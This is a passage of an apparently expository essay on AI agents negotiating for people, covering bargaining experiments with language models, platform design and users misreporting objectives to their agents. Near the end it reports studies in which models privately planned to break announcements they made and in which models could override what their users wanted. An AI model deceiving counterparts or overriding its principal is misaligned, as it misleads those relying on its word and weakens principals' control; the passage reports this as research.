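How such a leak affects the victim depends on the agent's limit. Suppose a buyer's agent offers $300 but is authorized to pay $500. If the seller learns this, the price will rise. But if the agent can't pay more than $300, and the seller would rather accept that than lose the sale, the buyer benefits from the leak, as Schelling's buyer benefited when the seller knew about his bet.

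Aggression can also be profitable when a refusal doesn't end the negotiation. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people with language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and with custom statistical agents, in a game where groups of three trade coloured chips. The statistical agents earned the most, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. A player whose proposal is rejected in this game loses only that trade, and more turns follow, whereas an opponent who walked away from "The Art of the Deal" ended the whole negotiation.

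### Separating the model from the prompt

In both of these studies, people decided for themselves whether they wanted tough agents. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) instead assigned models and instructions systematically. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents for a seller, who makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer, who resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and earn nothing if they don't agree.

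Liang and Xu tested a weaker, a middling and a leading model from each of three companies: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI; Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3-Pro from Google; and Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Max from Alibaba. Stronger models mainly improved the deals overall. The weaker models were told not to agree to contracts that lost money for one side, but did so 19 per cent of the time. The leading models never did so when each bargained with a copy of itself.

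How the two sides split the gains depended more on which company's models they used. The table gives the leading models' average shares. The figure for Qwen3-Max buying from the other two models is calculated from the results for individual pairings.

| Model | Share when buying from its own copy | Share when buying from the other two models | Share when selling to the other two models |
|---|---|---|---|
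| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

Qwen3-Max looks like a strong buyer when it bargains with itself, but much of its success comes from facing a soft seller. Gemini-3-Pro did best in both roles against other companies' models. Its opening offers claimed 82 to 92 per cent of the gains, but every one of these negotiations ended in a deal. So strong demands don't always cause an impasse, at least between agents that can negotiate for up to ten rounds.

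The part of the study on patience is closest to the theory of commitment. Each prompt specifies the agent's patience, the share of a deal's value that remains after each round of delay. At a patience of 0.9, a deal made one round later is worth 90 per cent as much, and at 0.4, 40 per cent as much. Each agent knows both sides' patience. In theory, the more patient side should get more, because it loses less by waiting.

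| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |

The agents moved in the predicted direction, but less than half as far as predicted. Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how agents divided the gains, but their analysis explained only about 15 per cent of the total variation.

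The patience a principal specifies in the prompt can differ from its real patience. A firm in a hurry could tell its agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time, which would be a hawkish objective in the sense used earlier. Liang and Xu prompted one side with patience values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, kept the other side at 0.9, and scored the results by the principal's real patience. The table shows how many of the nine models did best on average with each kind of instruction.

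| Principal and its real patience | Accurate figure | Overstated patience | Understated patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, 0.9 | 9 | Not tested | 0 |
| Buyer, 0.9 | 4 | Not tested | 5 |
| Seller, 0.7 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Buyer, 0.7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The third row fits the theory well. Most moderately patient sellers did better with an agent that bargained as if they were more patient. But the theory doesn't explain why some buyers gained by understating their patience. Less patient agents reached agreement sooner, in 2.6 rounds on average when the buyer's patience was 0.4, compared with 3.4 rounds when both sides' patience was 0.9. Some buyers may therefore have gained just because their agents spent less time bargaining.

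Even the sellers' gains may not come entirely from commitment. Changing the figure in the prompt changed both how the seller's agent behaved and what the buyer's agent knew about its opponent, and only the second is a commitment effect. To separate the two, researchers would need negotiations in which the other side doesn't know the figure, which Liang and Xu leave to future work.

Liang and Xu wrote the prompts themselves, and results may vary more when ordinary people write them. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell on their behalf, and compared the outcomes with negotiations between humans in the same setting. The agents' outcomes were, if anything, more spread out than the humans', even though the agents were built on the same technology.

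Imas and colleagues also matched each agent with different opponents, so they could separate the influence of the person who wrote its instructions from that of its opponent. Who wrote the instructions often mattered more than the information or code that agents shared. The writers' personality and demographic traits, such as gender, helped predict how well their agents did, although the agents knew nothing about these traits. Some effects were the reverse of those in human negotiations. People also differed in "machine fluency", the researchers' term for the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue their actual aims.

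Anthropic acknowledges that this result is somewhat at odds with *Project Deal*. Both results could be right if a general request to be aggressive has little effect but specific instructions, such as what to ask for and when to stop, have a large one. Neither shows that principals gained by giving agents different aims from their own. Differences in machine fluency suggest that some agents may have had different aims from their principals by accident.

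### When both sides choose an agent

Choosing an AI agent can itself be a game, like the owners' choice of managers. Madmon and Tennenholtz call it the agent design game in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. In one of their invented examples, two firms each choose between a strong, expensive model and a cheap one. The second firm can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which improves its bargaining position.

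The first firm prefers the cheap model and the second prefers the cheap model with the tool, regardless of what the other does. Each therefore gets 3.90, but they would get 3.91 and 4.23 if both used strong models without the tool. If a platform banned the tool, both firms would choose the cheap model and get 4.62 and 3.85. The ban would raise the total from 7.80 to 8.47 but leave the second firm slightly worse off, so it might oppose the ban.

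Madmon and Tennenholtz then build a game from data on real language models. Two players, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them, and Alice's agent makes the first offer. The payoffs come from an existing set of negotiations between every pair of models, averaged over many kinds of market. The game has a single equilibrium, in which Alice uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Bob uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their average payoffs are 0.047 and 0.026.

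Other pairs of models would have earned more in total. Madmon and Tennenholtz consider two ways in which a platform could move the players towards them:

- **A restricted menu.** If the platform offers only Google's Gemini models, without Gemini 1.5 Flash, Alice chooses Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bob chooses Gemini 2.0 Flash. Their total payoff rises by about 11 per cent.
- **Conditional vouchers.** The platform recommends a pair of models, drawn at random from a carefully chosen distribution, and pays the players only if both follow the recommendation. The total rises by about 30 per cent.

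The restricted menu works only because it leaves out Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model were available, the game would have another equilibrium in which both players choose it, and their total payoff there would be lower than before the platform intervened. The vouchers keep every model available, but on average they cost about a third of what they add to the total payoff.

These figures show that choices of AI agent that make sense for each person can be wasteful for the group. They don't show that toughness causes the waste, because a model might earn more by being stubborn, calculating well or finding better deals for both sides. The 13 models are also old, and adding a new one could change the equilibrium because each model's payoff depends on which others are available.

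### Misreporting to one's own agent

Someone who can't change an agent's design may still be able to give it false information. Kolumbus and Nisan analyse this for *regret-minimising* agents, which learn from repeated play until no single fixed move would have done noticeably better against the moves the others made.

In the opening example, a firm gained by understating its production cost. When both firms can misreport, each reports 2/5 instead of 1/2, and both earn less than if both were honest. But misreporting doesn't always leave both sides worse off. The table gives one user's average payoff in three of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples.

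| Game | Both report truthfully | Only this user misreports | Both misreport, in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms choose quantities | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| This user has a move that is always better | 2 | Up to 3.5 | About 3 |
| A variant of matching pennies | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

In the second game, the user's agent would normally learn to play the better move every time, and the opponent's agent would learn a reply that suits the user badly. If the user exaggerates the value of the worse move, the agent plays it more often, and the opponent's agent switches to a reply that suits the user better. Both users are better off when both misreport. In the third game, the players have opposed interests, since one wants their moves to match and the other doesn't. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in two-move games of this kind, both users get exactly the same payoffs when they misreport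 in equilibrium as they would if they were honest.

The false reports work even if nobody sees them, because each agent responds to how the other has played and, over many rounds, adapts to the behaviour that a distorted objective produces. In the one-off market, by contrast, a secret contract gained nothing. In the quantity game, a firm that went back to reporting its true cost would at first earn about 0.035, more than the 0.031 it got by misreporting. But the rival's agent would then raise its output again, and the firm's earnings would fall to 0.028. The user therefore needs to keep to the false report for as long as the agents keep learning.

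People may also misreport because their agent serves them poorly, rather than to influence others. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) considers a setting where all agents follow fixed rules. The most a user can gain by misreporting is the payoff from the best action that any report could make their agent take, minus the payoff from the action it takes after an honest report. If the honest report already leads to that best action, the user has no reason to lie.

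Suppose a program in an auction bids whatever value its user reports. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, the user does best to report honestly. If the winner pays their own bid, an honest user who wins pays the item's full value and gains nothing, so it is better to report less. Kolumbus and Nisan found the reverse for regret-minimising agents. Their users do best to report honestly when winners pay their own bids, but can gain by misreporting when winners pay the second-highest bid. A false report could therefore be an attempt to influence rivals, or just a way to get sensible bids from a crude program.

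### How far the commitment argument holds for AI agents

A principal can gain from a tougher objective only if its agent acts on it. Language models do this to a fair extent. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which assigning models altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish roles changed how much they gave away and how often they cooperated. It also describes a study in which models that adhered more strongly to their earlier training could override what the user wanted, so a principal who asks for a ruthless agent may not get one. Further training can work better than a prompt, as it did in the surrogate-goal experiments.

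The other side must also believe the agent has the objective, and an announcement may not be enough to convince them. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three leading models played six games over ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced what it would do and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had already planned to break more than 90 per cent of the announcements they broke. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another.

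Models also interpreted announcements differently. Some treated them as binding and others did not, which produced a gap in payoffs from the first round to the last. So an agent's claim that it will never accept less than $60, true or not, might sway one company's model but not another's.

Access to an agent's code or internal workings could be more convincing than what it says about itself. Duclaux and colleagues expect transparency to help leading language models cooperate, as it helped their simple programs, though they have not yet shown this. They suggest that tools for analysing a model's internal computation might reveal enough for other agents to predict its behaviour. Chassang's simulated farms could read each other's constitutions, but companies that send agents to bargain have strong reasons to keep their prompts secret.

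Even a credible objective gives no strategic advantage if the opponent doesn't respond to it. *LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four language models, including in situations where one side had more power. People adapted to their opponent's position, while the models made extreme opening demands and aimed for fixed outcomes regardless of their leverage. A tough delegate would gain little against such an opponent. The agents in Liang and Xu's study did respond to known differences in patience, so whether an opponent responds may depend on the model and on how clear its information about the other side is.

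A more direct experiment would give some sellers' agents a tough objective and, independently, tell some buyers' agents which objective they faced. If the tough objective helped sellers only when the buyer's agent knew about it, the gain would come from commitment. If it helped equally when hidden, it would simply be a better way to bargain. Letting both sides choose objectives would then show whether both end up with tough agents, and how many deals they lose because of it.
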